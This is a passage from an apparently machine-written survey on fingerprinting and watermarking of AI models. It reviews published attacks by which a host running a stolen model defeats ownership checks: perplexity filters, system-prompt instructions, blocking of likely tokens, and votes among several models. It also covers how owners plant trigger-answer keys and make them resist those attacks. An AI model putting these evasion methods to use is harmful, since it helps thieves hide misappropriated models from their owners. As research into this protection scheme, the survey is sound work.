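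The paper does not explain the difference. It may arise because GPT-2 breaks a Chinese character into several pieces, and the later pieces are easier to guess than the first, which lowers the average. The difference helps an owner little, because the host can just switch to a slightly larger scorer. Even at 90%, the match rate is about 10%, which meets only the most lenient threshold discussed so far.

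Other groups ran similar filters and put the threshold in different places.

| Keys | Tested by | Ordinary text used to set the threshold | Keys refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProFLingo | Nasery and colleagues | WildChat conversations, several thresholds | Up to 100% |
| RoFL | Nasery and colleagues | WildChat conversations, several thresholds | Up to 100% |
| MergePrint | Nasery and colleagues | WildChat conversations, several thresholds | Up to 100% |
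| RAFP | Tsai and colleagues | 95th percentile of 1,000 ShareGPT prompts | 100% |
| TRAP | *CoTSRF* (2025) | Highest score among ordinary reasoning questions | 100% |
| LLMPrint | Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* | 99.9th percentile of 1,000 MMLU exam questions | 19% |

ShareGPT is another collection of chatbot conversations, and MMLU is a standard multiple-choice exam for language models. TRAP uses GCG to find a suffix that makes the model output a secret number. Tsai and colleagues' threshold is set to refuse 5% of ordinary prompts, which has the same consequences for customers as in the image case. The *CoTSRF* threshold refuses none of the ordinary questions used to set it and still stopped every TRAP key. A crude filter was enough in both tests because the keys were so far from normal text.

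LLMPrint, Hu and colleagues' own scheme, is the exception. It also uses GCG, but about four in five of its keys passed the filter. Each key begins with a plain instruction, "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary", and GCG searches only for the 20 tokens after it. Those tokens only have to make the model slightly prefer one word over another, such as "cat" over "dog", while a RoFL key has to force a whole reply.

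The threshold was also lenient. In the *CoTSRF* test, GPT-2 gave one ordinary question a perplexity of 1,204.5, and a GPT-2 threshold that lets nearly everything through may be just as high. Hu and colleagues did not try a stricter one, so their result doesn't show how well LLMPrint would do against Tsai and colleagues' filter.

LLMPrint's results count against Nasery and colleagues' claim that the search for keys cannot avoid unnatural prompts without losing effectiveness. With only the keys that passed the filter, LLMPrint recognised 92.2% of the models that others had derived from Llama-3-8B by further training, compared with 94.4% with all its keys. By contrast, when Tsai and colleagues made their search penalise perplexity, the filter refused only 10% to 20% of the keys, but fewer of the keys still worked after the model was trained further.

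All 300 LLMPrint prompts open with the same sentence, and the owner sends each one 100 times. A host that has read the paper could block any prompt that opens with that sentence, without measuring perplexity.

A host cannot copy a perplexity threshold from a paper, because the scores depend on the model that computes them. *FPEdit* (2025) uses short English phrases as keys and reports an average perplexity of 43 for them, scored by Llama-2-7B-Chat. *Construction-Driven Injection* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 153 for natural-language keys of this type, scored by an unmarked Qwen model. On that scale, English instructions from the Alpaca dataset averaged 89.5, with a standard deviation of 80, and the garbled keys of Instructional Fingerprinting averaged about 1,300, with a standard deviation of 380. A threshold of 250 would lie two standard deviations above the Alpaca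 average and nearly three below the average for the garbled keys. It would also flag some of the natural-language keys, whose scores vary by almost as much as their average.

*EverTracer*, *CTCC* and *From Construction to Injection* (2025) each propose new keys and use perplexity to compare them with older ones. They show the same pattern, with garbled and optimised keys scoring far above ordinary instructions and keys made of ordinary questions, such as those of Chain-and-Hash, not doing so.

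### Keywords and instructions to the model

Chain-and-Hash, a scheme by two Microsoft researchers, pairs an unusual but readable question with a word chosen by a cryptographic function. In one example, the question is about the function of a bougainvillea's thorny branch, and the key answer is "Every". A perplexity filter is unlikely to flag such a readable question, so a host might instead ask the stolen model itself to check prompts for anything suspicious. Generation Revision Intervention (GRI), an attack by Wu and colleagues, does this with two additions to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a service places before every customer's message.

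The host can add two instructions for the model. The first is a security review, in which the model checks each query for special keywords or strange patterns. If it finds any, the service blocks the reply or returns a stock sentence such as "this is a good model". The second is a chain-of-thought instruction to reason step by step towards an accurate answer that fits the question. For example, if the key answer to a question about thorns is "Every", which does not fit the question, this instruction should push the model towards a normal answer. The attack does not change the model's weights and adds only a little time to each reply.

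Wu and colleagues tested GRI on fifteen models of up to about 8 billion weights, with ten keys in each. The owner inserted the keys either by training all the weights or by training only a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA. The table gives match rates before and after the attack, averaged over the fifteen models from their published results.

| Scheme | Keys trained in with LoRA | Keys trained in with all weights |
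|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 82% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Chain-and-Hash | 57% → 25% | 99% → 99% |
| Implicit Fingerprint | 91% → 76% | 100% → 100% |

Implicit Fingerprint is Wu and colleagues' own scheme, in which the key answer is a fluent sentence that fits the question. The attack completely defeated both versions of Instructional Fingerprinting. Against Chain-and-Hash, it worked only where LoRA had planted the keys weakly. Where the owner had trained all the weights, telling the model to reason carefully made almost no difference, presumably because the model had memorised the answer too firmly. Wu and colleagues describe existing schemes as highly vulnerable to GRI, but the results in the right-hand column do not support this for Chain-and-Hash.

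The results of a later test match that column. *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes most of the people behind GRI, used GRI as a baseline on models whose owners had trained all the weights. GRI's attack success rate was 100% against Instructional Fingerprinting and 0% against both Chain-and-Hash and Implicit Fingerprint. Fu and colleagues attribute the success to explicit keywords such as "FINGERPRINT" and "SECRET", which the other two schemes do not use. When a mark is well planted, then, GRI in effect searches for keywords, and an owner can defeat it by leaving those words out.

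The review might mistake ordinary prompts for key queries, since people ask chatbots about crime-scene fingerprints and browser fingerprinting, and programmers paste in code with variables named "secret". It is unclear how often GRI would spoil the answer to an honest prompt, because Wu and colleagues' benchmark tests compare models before and after the owner plants the keys.

A host can also use an existing, more general detector. Hu and colleagues tried DataSentinel, which uses a fine-tuned 7-billion-weight model to catch prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions). It let 95% of the LLMPrint keys through. A detector trained to recognise one kind of suspicious prompt evidently does not recognise keys, even when a similar search produced them.

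### Screening for mixed languages

Some owners write keys that switch between languages within a sentence. Every word is a real word, so the perplexity stays low, but few customers would type such a sentence by accident. A host can look for the switching with a language identifier, a small program that guesses a text's language. Cui and colleagues tested two free ones, fastText's lid.176 and CLD3, on keys in twelve languages including Bengali, Polish and Thai. They counted a prompt as flagged if the identifier labelled it as mixed or as an unexpected language.

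| Prompt | fastText | CLD3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question in the expected language | 3.0% | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| Mixed-language key on its own | 38.0% | 36.8% | 37.4% |
| The same kind of key inside a question in one main language | 4.0% | 4.2% | 4.1% |

The identifier helps the host against bare keys. Flagging 37% of them would leave a match rate of about 63%, which fails an ownership check that requires 80% but passes one that requires 30%. When the owner wraps keys in longer questions, the identifier flags 4.1% of them, hardly more than the 3.1% of honest questions it flags. Cui and colleagues' whole set has 132 keys, so if each counts once, that gap is about one key.

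Cui and colleagues call these rates a preliminary estimate, and they designed the keys themselves. The flagging rule also depends on the host knowing which language to expect. A service with customers in many countries does not know this and would have to rely only on signs of mixing.

### Code, rare languages and pasted data

A perplexity filter cannot tell a key from other text that the small model predicts poorly. Customers send plenty of such text, including program code, error logs, spreadsheets, chemical formulas and messages in languages that were scarce in the small model's training data. GPT-2 was trained mostly on English web pages, so it may give an ordinary question in Thai about as high a perplexity as a garbled key.

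A host can block fewer of its foreign customers' prompts by scoring perplexity with a model that has seen many languages, but it will then also let Cui and colleagues' mixed-language keys through. Under a Qwen model, which has seen many languages, these keys average a perplexity of 96, close to the 89.5 of the English instructions.

Even a perfect scorer gives random data a high perplexity. Suppose a customer pastes a list of random serial numbers and the scorer reads digits in groups of three. The best it can do is give each group a probability of 1 in 1,000, for a log-perplexity of 6.9, which is much closer to the garbled key in the example above than to the question about rice. The host could exempt pasted blocks from the filter, but an owner could then put keys inside them.

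Nobody appears to have published a false-alarm rate for this kind of traffic in an ownership check. Nasery and colleagues measured utility on four benchmarks that test instruction following, school mathematics, graduate-level science and trivia. They counted a refused question as a wrong answer and found little or no loss, so the filter rarely refuses tidy questions of these kinds. Their comparison with WildChat is closer to real traffic, but it gives one curve for all conversations, and a filter could do well on that curve while refusing most messages in one language. Tsai and colleagues come closest to testing programmers' queries, in an appendix where they compare their keys with requests for code.

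These gaps matter more for services that do more than chat. Nasery and colleagues tested mainly chat models, and none that use tools or reason at length before answering. A model that uses tools receives file contents, search results and program output as well as the customer's words, and it may be called dozens of times per task. If a filter wrongly refuses 1% of calls, independently of one another, a task that takes 50 calls has about a 40% chance of at least one refusal. A host with such customers would need a much higher threshold than a chatbot operator.

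Long inputs also weaken the filter, because the score is an average over the whole prompt. If a prompt contains 32 garbled tokens with a log-perplexity of 9.2 and 968 ordinary tokens at 2.3, its average is only 2.5. To catch such a key, the host would have to score short stretches separately, which gives each prompt many more chances to set off a false alarm. The tests of these filters do not show whether a key in such a long prompt would still produce its answer.

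An instruction such as GRI's might or might not work on reasoning models. A model that reasons before it answers might detect that a prompt looks like a test, or reject an answer that makes no sense. It might also just repeat what it has memorised, as the smaller models did when their owners had trained all the weights.

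## Suppressing the key answer without recognising the query

An owner can get past filters on incoming text by using ordinary questions as keys. The key answer is harder to disguise, because it proves ownership only if an unmarked model would be unlikely to give it. In Chain-and-Hash, for example, the marked model answers a question about a bougainvillea's thorny branch with "Every", a strange reply that it gives with unusual certainty. The host can see that certainty because it runs the model, so it can interfere with the answers without filtering the queries.

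### Blocking the likeliest words

To write each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the service picks one. The host could make that choice more random for all customers by raising the temperature setting. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a model with 1,024 keys and found that utility fell faster than the match rate. Adding standing instructions to every query worked better for the host and cut the match rate from 99.2% to 55.1%. When the owner had used a variety of such instructions while training the keys into the model, the match rate stayed at 98.5%.

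Nasery and colleagues designed three methods that disrupt key answers more than ordinary ones. In the simplest, the host excludes the most likely tokens at the start of each answer and picks from the rest. An ordinary question usually has several good openings, so customers' answers get only slightly worse. When asked the bougainvillea question, the marked model can't start with "Every", so it starts with "The" and describes the thorns.

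This method fails in two ways. First, training on a key also raises the probability of near-spellings of its answer. If the answer is "Paris", the likeliest tokens might be "Paris", "paris", "The" and "Par", so a host that blocks only "Paris" will probably return "paris". Second, the key answer can appear later in the response. One of Nasery and colleagues' keys had the answer "Pl". With the likeliest openings blocked, the model wrote "Answer:" and then began its next word with "Pl".

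To suppress near-spellings of the key answer, the host blocks the most likely first tokens for several steps, along with any word that starts with one of them or is itself the start of one. To catch a delayed answer, the host has the model draft several continuations, each from a different opening, and looks for a word that keeps recurring with high probability. For example, "The city of Paris" and "Capital of France is Paris" both contain "Paris". The host then lowers that word's probability in the answer it delivers. This method poses the greatest risk to honest customers, because the recurring word in drafts of a factual answer is usually the correct one.

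How well these methods work depends on how the owner compares the response with the key answer. The table shows Nasery and colleagues' three rules applied to a question about the capital of France, ignoring capitalisation.

| Key answer | Response | Prefix rule: response begins with the key answer | Substring rule: key answer appears anywhere | Keyword rule: "Paris" appears anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
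| Paris | Paris | Match | Match | Match |
| Paris | The capital of France is Paris | No match | Match | Match |
| The capital of France is Paris | Paris is the capital of France | No match | No match | Match |
| Either | I am not sure | No match | No match | No match |

In a test on Instructional Fingerprinting, blocking the most likely tokens had an attack success rate of 80% under the prefix rule but only 38% under the keyword rule. The look-ahead method cut the match rate under the keyword rule to 12.5%.

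### Blocking only where the model is too sure

A host that blocks likely words in every answer makes its service worse, especially for short factual answers. Across Nasery and colleagues' four benchmarks, performance fell most on the trivia questions, and it fell less for larger models than for small ones.

The host can limit the damage by blocking the likeliest token only when its probability exceeds a threshold, such as 0.9. Training on a key pushes the probability of the key answer towards 1, whereas the model usually spreads the probability over several tokens when it begins an ordinary answer. With this rule, the model answered the bougainvillea question with a sensible account of thorns as a defence against herbivores. When the host blocked the top token at each of the first eight steps regardless of confidence, the model wrote about "B-brachysomes", which do not exist.

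False alarms occur when an honest question has one obvious answer. For example, a good model is nearly certain that the capital of France is Paris, so the host may block the right word. Calls to software tools probably have the same problem, since they start with fixed punctuation and a fixed name that the model almost always produces. The host would have to exempt these calls from blocking.

### Results by scheme and matching rule

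Nasery and colleagues combined blocking with the confidence test and tried it on six schemes that train or edit fixed answers into a model. They let the host interfere with at most the first 16 tokens. The owner sent each query once, or in four wordings for EditMF, and read up to 24 tokens of the response. Utility is the average score on the four benchmarks relative to the same model without the attack. They measured it on unmarked models, so it excludes any damage from the marking itself.

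| Scheme | Keys | Most lenient rule reported | Attack success rate | Utility lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 16 | Keyword | 100% | Under 5% |
| Chain-and-Hash | 128 | Substring | 95% | Under 6% |
| Perinucleus | 16 | Substring | 100% | Under 5% |
| Implicit Fingerprint | 16 | At least 90% word overlap | 100% | Under 10% |
| FPEdit | 16 | Substring | About 90% | About 10% |
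| EditMF, Qwen model | 16 | Keyword, in any of four wordings | About 95% | Almost none |
| EditMF, Llama model | 16 | Keyword, in any of four wordings | About 70% | Almost none |

Under the prefix rule, the host reached 100% success against Instructional Fingerprinting, Chain-and-Hash and Perinucleus. Perinucleus, the scheme from *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, pairs an ordinary question with a plausible but uncommon answer. An owner who relies on the prefix rule can therefore expect to learn almost nothing from a host that interferes with answers.

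Suppressing the key answer worked against Instructional Fingerprinting partly because of how the method keeps that answer from appearing by accident. It also trains the model to answer queries that resemble the key with "I am sorry, this is a random message". As a result, the second most likely first word after a real key is often "I", and when the host blocks the most likely one, the model outputs this apology instead of the key answer.

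Chain-and-Hash resists suppression slightly better because its owner trains the model with random tokens around each question, so the model can give the key answer several words into its response. An owner might benefit from requesting longer answers, since the host in these tests stopped interfering after 16 tokens. Nasery and colleagues did not test this, and a host could interfere for longer but would lose more utility.

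FPEdit inserts its keys by editing a small set of the model's weights. Attacking it reduced the stolen model's utility more than attacking most other schemes did. Nasery and colleagues found that the model gave the key answers with lower confidence, so the confidence test detected fewer of them. Their overview lists a 100% attack success rate for FPEdit, but their detailed results support only about 90% under the substring rule.

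EditMF plants invented facts, such as the protagonist of a novel that does not exist. Blocking near-spellings did little to suppress them. The look-ahead method suppressed every key when the owner asked each question once, but the owner recovered some matches by asking in four wordings and accepting any correct reply. On the Llama model, the owner still recovered about 30% of the 16 keys, or roughly five invented names. An unmarked model has practically no chance of guessing even one, so an attack success rate of 70% would not protect the host if the owner sets the threshold by what chance could produce.

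### What lenient matching costs the owner

Lenient matching suits EditMF because its key answers are rare. Many schemes use answers that an innocent model could easily include in a response. One such answer, "Every", is a common English word. Another, "Pl", occurs inside "plant" and "explanation", so an owner who ignores capitalisation and word boundaries will find it in many innocent responses. One *FPEdit* key, "CORE ARCHITECTURE", has the answer "TRANSFORMER", the design used in nearly all current language models. An innocent model may well mention transformers in reply, though it is less likely to begin with the word.

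This is why some designers keep the strict rule. *FPEdit* counts a match only when the response begins with the key answer, and deliberately does not make its keys work in paraphrase, because broader triggers would produce more accidental matches. Cui and colleagues still used the prefix rule in 2026. In their threat model, the host may alter the weights or filter unusual inputs but does not edit answers, so their results provide little evidence about the attacks described here.

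With Implicit Fingerprint, an answer can keep most of the key answer's words and still not count as a match. One of its queries asks for a ten-word summary of scientific journals and mentions 2014–2015, fossil fuels, bleaching and anonymity. The key answer is "Journals discussed 2014–2015 environmental issues, fossil fuels, bleaching, and anonymity." With the host interfering, the model wrote "Global environmental issues 2014–2015: fossil fuels, bleaching, and anonymity," which keeps seven of the key answer's ten words in the same order. The owner cannot count this as a match because the query supplies most of those words, and an unmarked model would use them too. Nasery and colleagues set the required overlap at 90% for that reason, and the host's interference brought every answer below it.

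A more tolerant check needs key answers that leave room for errors. *Towards Secure Model Sharing with Approximate Fingerprints* (Nasery and Oh, 2025) proposes approximate memorisation and approximate matching for this purpose. *iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) works out one version in detail. The owner trains the model to return the original text when given a version encoded by a secret encoder, then sends an encoded string to the service. The training target also includes an error-correcting code, extra symbols that let the owner restore damaged parts of the answer. The owner then compares the restored text with the original using BLEU, a score of how many short word sequences two texts share, and accepts anything above a threshold.

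Xiong and colleagues applied six kinds of edit to the finished responses, including deleting words, swapping in synonyms and paraphrasing. *iSeal* still verified ownership every time, while schemes that rely on exact matching failed under edits such as word deletion. They did not try blocking words as the model writes them. *iSeal*'s queries are also conspicuous again because they are strings of hexadecimal characters, so the filters described in the previous section would probably stop them before the matching rule came into play.

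### Lower confidence and forgetting

An owner might instead try to beat the confidence test by training the keys less thoroughly, so that the model gives "Every" a probability of 0.6 rather than 0.99. But Nasery and colleagues argue that such keys are more likely to disappear when the host trains the model further on ordinary data.

Their evidence comes from *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, which trained a marked model on unrelated instructions and compared the keys that survived with those that did not. The forgotten keys had a higher loss on the marked model, meaning that it had given their answers a lower probability. This correlation among keys inserted in the same way suggests that weakly learned keys are fragile, but not that every method of inserting a less confident key produces a fragile one. The study raised key survival from 97.1% to 99.3% by simulating further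 training while inserting the keys, so owners have some control over persistence apart from how strongly they train the keys.

FPEdit looks like a counterexample, since Nasery and colleagues found its answers less confident but its designers found them very durable. The designers trained four marked models further on three sets of instructions. The match rate averaged 98.25% when this training changed all the weights and 99.58% when it used LoRA. For the same sort of keys inserted by ordinary training, the rates were about 78% and 74%.

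The case is weaker than it looks, because the keys in *FPEdit*'s own models were probably not low in confidence. *FPEdit* sampled each of ten keys ten times on each of four models and got the key answer in all 400 responses before further training. Its sampling settings discard the least likely tokens, which make up roughly the last 5% of the probability. An answer with a probability of 95% therefore always appears, while one with 90% would fail about once in twenty tries. For all 400 responses to give the key answer, most of the answers must have had probabilities near 95% or above, which a threshold of 0.9 would catch.

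Nasery and colleagues used different models, and the edits may have taken hold less firmly in theirs. Settling this would require measuring confidence and survival on the same marked models, which neither group did. Until someone does, an owner should assume that lower confidence makes a mark somewhat less durable, and should test any scheme claimed to avoid this.

### Marks spread over many words

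An owner can also do without a fixed answer. In Domain-Specific Watermarks, a scheme by Gloaguen and colleagues, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, with a new division depending on the token before. The owner trains the model to favour green tokens when it writes about a chosen subject, such as health. No single answer looks odd, and the owner checks the service by counting green tokens. If a fraction γ of the vocabulary is green, a response of *L* tokens with *N* green ones gets the score

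$$z = \frac{N - \gamma L}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)L}}$$

If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, an unmarked model should produce about 50 green tokens in 200. If the service produces 80, the score is 4.9. An unmarked model scores above 4 about three times in 100,000.

Blocking the most likely word does not remove this mark, so the host in Nasery and colleagues' experiments tried to learn the green lists. It compared the word pairs that the stolen model prefers with those preferred by another model that splits text into the same tokens. The comparison worked partly because the mark also appeared in text outside its intended subject. When the researchers prompted the marked model with single common words, about 35% of the resulting texts carried a detectable mark. The host then lowered the probability of tokens it believed to be green.

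The attack success rate was 65%, with about 92% of utility left. A key query fails when its response is no longer significant at the 1% level, meaning that unmarked text would show as strong a signal more than one time in a hundred. The median p-value over 100 queries rose from about 10<sup>−11</sup> to about 0.05.

The 65% does not make the host safe, because 35 out of 100 responses are still significant, where an unmarked model should give about one. If the responses are reasonably independent, chance cannot plausibly explain the difference. Nasery and colleagues point out that an owner can combine several queries. They add that a host could find out the chosen subject and block questions about it, but would then lose every honest customer who asks about health.

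The mark also makes the model worse for its owner. *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (Hwang, Nasery and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a model marked in French. Accuracy on French benchmark tests fell only from 64% to 61%, in line with earlier reports of little damage. But when the model wrote stories in French, the average quality score from an AI judge dropped from 7.76 to 3.73 out of 10. French-speaking customers would notice the worse writing, and a host looking for the marked subject might too.

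Hwang and colleagues address this by favouring a green token only where the unmarked model scores it nearly as high as its first choice. This makes the watermark too weak to detect in one response, so the owner combines evidence from up to 1,000 queries. In their best settings, the text scored only 2% to 4% higher than the unmarked model's text on a measure of how unpredictable it was to an independent model. The older method more than doubled that score at moderate strength.

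This should make confidence tests useless to the host, since the mark sits where the original model was uncertain. Hwang and colleagues showed that it survives changes to the temperature and system prompt, weight compression, pruning and further training. They did not test a host that tries to learn the green lists, so it is unclear whether a thinner mark is also harder to steal.

### Outvoting the marked model

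A host with several models can suppress a key answer without checking confidence, because only one of them was trained to give it. Hitaj and Mancini tested their majority vote on seven classifiers of handwritten digits. Each classifier had its own ten abstract pictures as keys and, when queried alone, gave the key answer to all of them. When the service returned the digit with the most votes, breaking ties at random, each owner could verify at most 25.5% of its keys on average. With three classifiers, the figure was 34%.

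The vote works less well on abstract pictures than it would on stamped photographs. An abstract picture has no right label, so the other classifiers often disagree about it, and the tie-break can then pick the key answer. With three classifiers, the key answer would come out about 43% of the time if the other two guessed independently among ten classes. The measured rate was 34%, but with ten keys for each of three models, the gap may be chance.

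A match rate of 34% is well above what an unmarked classifier should score, but it fails any strict threshold. A lenient threshold would not have helped the owners in Hitaj and Mancini's study, because they had too few keys. With ten keys, 34% is only three or four matches, and an unmarked ten-class model gets three or more by chance about 7% of the time.

Fu and colleagues adapted the vote to language models in two ways. One is a token filter that runs while the models generate text. Each of three models lists its 20 most likely next tokens, and the host keeps only tokens that appear on at least two lists, unless two lists have nothing in common. The host then averages the models' probabilities and picks the most likely token. After the bougainvillea question, "Every" would be at the top of one list and probably missing from the other two, while "The" would be on all three.

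In their sentence verification, each model writes a complete response, then scores the other models' responses by perplexity and votes for the one with the lowest score. The service delivers the response with the most votes or, in a tie, the response from a main model chosen in advance.

Fu and colleagues tested six main models, each with two helpers, using ten keys per model. The table gives average attack success rates against the main model's owner.

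| Scheme in the main model | Token filter | Sentence verification |
|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 100% | 98% |
| Chain-and-Hash | 100% | 100% |
| Implicit Fingerprint | 100% | 78% |

Sentence verification did worst against Implicit Fingerprint, whose fluent answers get higher probabilities from the other models. With LLaMA2-7B as the main model, it stopped only half of those keys. The token filter depends on short lists. When Fu and colleagues had each model list 30 tokens, the success rate in one combination fell from 100% to 90%, probably because more words of the key answer appeared on the other lists.

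Averaging the models without the filter was unreliable. UniTE, an existing method that pools the models' most likely tokens and averages their probabilities, had success rates from 0% to 100%. A marked model that puts all its probability on "Every" gives that word a third of the total, which can be enough for it to be chosen when the other two models split theirs among several openings.

Fu and colleagues counted a match only when the response equalled the key answer, which is the strictest rule an owner could use. The vote replaces whole sentences or removes unfamiliar words, so it would probably also defeat a keyword rule for Chain-and-Hash. It is less clear whether the vote would defeat lenient matching for Implicit Fingerprint, whose answers consist of words that other models might choose anyway, but such matching would also flag models that were not stolen.

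The token filter did not reduce utility on the six benchmarks tested, where it matched or exceeded the best single model in every combination. Sentence verification sometimes did worse than the best model when the three models differed widely in quality. The host needs more computing power, since it has to run three models for every customer.

### Whether the vote fits a realistic host

Nasery and colleagues assume that the host has no second model as good as the stolen one, which rules out this kind of host. Many of Fu and colleagues' combinations do look artificial by that standard. For example, they protect LLaMA2-7B with two newer and better models.

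They reply that every model in the group carries some owner's mark, so the host has no safe model to fall back on. That fits a host that has stolen from several owners or breaks the licences of several published models. Each model is a risk by itself, but combining them hides them all. When Fu and colleagues let all the owners check at once, the token filter still stopped at least 90% of each owner's keys, while sentence verification let half of one owner's keys through.

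A host with one outstanding stolen model and two ordinary models that it holds legally is more troubling for the owner of a leading model. Fu and colleagues did not test that arrangement directly, and most of their groups had strong helpers. They found that weaker helpers had little influence on the result of sentence verification, which limits the damage to customers but may also leave key answers in place. An owner whose model is far ahead of the rest has less reason to worry about votes than one whose model has several close rivals.

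Both experiments also assume that no two models share keys. Hitaj and Mancini justify this by noting that the models come from different companies, which do not know each other's secrets. But one company often publishes several models. If it puts the same keys into all of them, a host that combines two of these with a third model gets two votes for the key answer. The token filter would also fail, because the key answer's tokens would appear on two of the three lists with high probability.

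*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* works out a related case, in which an owner gives differently marked copies of one model to *N* customers and wants to know which of them leaked it. The owner puts each key into each copy with probability *p*. If *K* customers combine their copies, they can recognise a key whenever the copies disagree, but not when all *K* copies give the same key answer. Out of *M* keys, about *Mp<sup>K</sup>* are shared by all of them. With *p* = 1/(2*K*), the proof shows that the owner can identify at least one of the guilty customers, with a probability of error of at most δ, if

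$$M \geq 4K\,(2K)^K \ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

This form holds for two or more colluders and a reasonably large number of customers. For 100 customers and an error of 1%, it gives about 1,270 keys against two colluders and about 25,700 against three. That many keys is sufficient and may be more than necessary, but the number rises fast as colluders are added. The study verified about 99% of 4,096 keys in one model, which is enough for two colluders by this formula.

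Rival companies could get the same protection only by agreeing on common keys. A match would then show that the service runs models from the group, but not which members' models they are. A leak at one company would also expose the shared keys in every member's models, and the host could avoid the scheme by choosing models from outside the group. Sharing keys is therefore most useful to a single owner with several models worth stealing.

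## Choosing keys that look like ordinary queries

A host can catch a stamped photograph or a garbled prompt because customers hardly ever send such things. The owner can remove that advantage by drawing key queries from the same distribution as the pictures or questions customers submit, or from one very close to it. One of the criteria for a good fingerprint in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* is that keys should be "indistinguishable from natural user queries".

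If the owner's keys look exactly like ordinary queries, a filter flags them no more often than it flags customers' queries. For example, suppose a ten-class service is right 95% of the time and gives flagged queries a random label. To push the match rate on the keys below 80%, the host has to flag about 22% of them, and therefore about 22% of customers' queries. This lowers the accuracy customers see to about 76%.

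Keys that look like ordinary queries are harder to train into a model, because the model still has to treat them differently from other queries. If the key is a picture of a ship with a stamp on it, the model can learn a rule about stamps, but without the stamp it has to memorise that one picture, or the owner has to add a feature too faint for the host to notice.

### Ordinary photographs with a changed label

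Namba and Sakuma designed a watermark to withstand their own autoencoder attack. The owner picks 30 random photographs from the training data and gives each a wrong label without changing its pixels. For example, if a photograph of a ship is labeled "frog", the model learns to answer "frog" for that photograph and "ship" for other ships. The host sees queries without labels, so nothing in the picture distinguishes a key from an ordinary query.

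Such memorised exceptions are fragile. In Namba and Sakuma's preliminary experiments, pruning or retraining removed them at once. A model that relies on many small weights changes its answers when pruning deletes them. Their remedy, exponential weighting, makes the model rely on its large weights:

$$\theta'_i = \frac{\exp(|\theta_i|\,T)}{\max_j \exp(|\theta_j|\,T)}\;\theta_i$$

Here *θ<sub>i</sub>* is one weight in a layer, *θ′<sub>i</sub>* is the value the layer uses in its place, and *T* sets the strength of the effect. Namba and Sakuma used *T* = 2. The fraction is 1 for the largest weight in the layer and shrinks for smaller ones. A layer with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 therefore computes with 1, 0.18 and 0.017.

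The owner first trains the model normally, then switches every layer to the weighted values and trains it again on the ordinary data and the keys. Small weights now have almost no influence, so the training has to store the key answers in the large ones, which pruning leaves in place. In the example, deleting the smallest weight removes 6% of the layer's total weight without exponential weighting and 1.4% with it.

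Namba and Sakuma measured how well the match rate separates a marked model from an unmarked one, using AUC, where 1 is perfect. With 20 key queries, the AUC was 1 on all four image datasets, both under pruning and under the autoencoder attack. None of the nine older kinds of key achieved that. With only five queries, the worst AUC was about 0.85, for pruned traffic-sign models. The watermark lowered accuracy by at most half a percentage point. On the ten-class photographs, the pruning that weakened the keys most also cut the model's accuracy from 92.0% to 82.5%.

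These figures are less impressive than they look, because an unmarked model labels an ordinary ship "ship" and matches almost no keys. A marked model can therefore reach an AUC of 1 even if it no longer matches many of its keys. An owner who requires a match rate close to 1 could still fail to prove ownership.

The pictures in Namba and Sakuma's keys are perfectly indistinguishable from training samples, as they claim, but the host can also check how the stolen model responds to them. If the model memorised the exact pixels, a slight reconstruction of the image may change its answer from the key label "frog" back to the true label "ship", and the host's divergence test would flag the query. The risk seems moderate, because Lee and colleagues ran a test of this kind and found label-changed keys the hardest to detect overall.

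The owner should also keep the key photographs private. If they come from a published collection, the host can run the whole collection through the stolen model and list the photographs where the model's answer differs from the published label. That list would include the keys, along with the model's ordinary mistakes.

### A logo too faint to see

Li, Zhang and colleagues, who designed the "blind" watermark, object that changed labels do not connect a model to its creator, because anybody can collect photographs that a model gets wrong and present them as keys. Adi and colleagues' cryptographic commitment would answer much of this objection, but Li and colleagues instead build the owner's logo into the key pictures.

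Their method trains three networks together. An encoder takes a photograph and the logo and produces a nearly identical photograph. A discriminator tries to tell the encoder's pictures from untouched ones. The classifier that the owner wants to mark learns to label ordinary photographs correctly and to give the encoder's pictures their key answers. In each training step, the classifier sees 100 ordinary pictures and 20 keys.

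The encoder learns by minimising a sum of four penalties:

$$3 \times \text{pixel change} + 5 \times \text{structural change} + 0.1 \times \text{detection} + 0.01 \times \text{missed key answer}$$

The first two penalties keep the new picture close to the original, pixel by pixel and in its overall structure. The third rises when the discriminator detects the encoder's changes, and the fourth rises when the classifier fails to give the key answer. Li and colleagues found the four multipliers by trying many combinations. They describe a trade-off in which a smaller change to the picture hides the key better, while a larger one makes the key answer easier to teach.

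Researchers marked 15 classifiers of handwritten digits and ten-class photographs, using 1% of the training pictures as keys and giving each key a random label. The marked models returned the assigned label for more than 90% of the keys, compared with 9% to 13% for unmarked models. Marking reduced accuracy by up to about 0.66 percentage points. Further training weakened the watermark only slowly. After 100 rounds, the match rate of the worst of five classifiers had fallen from 97% to 87.5%.

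The hidden logo is also harder to forge than a visible stamp. When Li and colleagues put the "TEST" stamp on new photographs, a model marked with that stamp gave the key answer more than 91% of the time, so a thief who sees one key can make others. The encoder changes each picture differently, and copying its changes onto another photograph does not produce a key. When Li and colleagues trained the encoder and classifier five times from different random starting points, each encoder's keys worked well only on the classifier trained with it, though one mismatched pair reached 68%.

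The better of the two detectors tried on this watermark reached an AUC of only 0.65, compared with 0.98 on the older kinds of key. If its scores for keys and for ordinary queries follow bell curves of equal width, the host can catch about 14% of the keys while flagging 5% of ordinary queries, so the match rate would stay above 80%.

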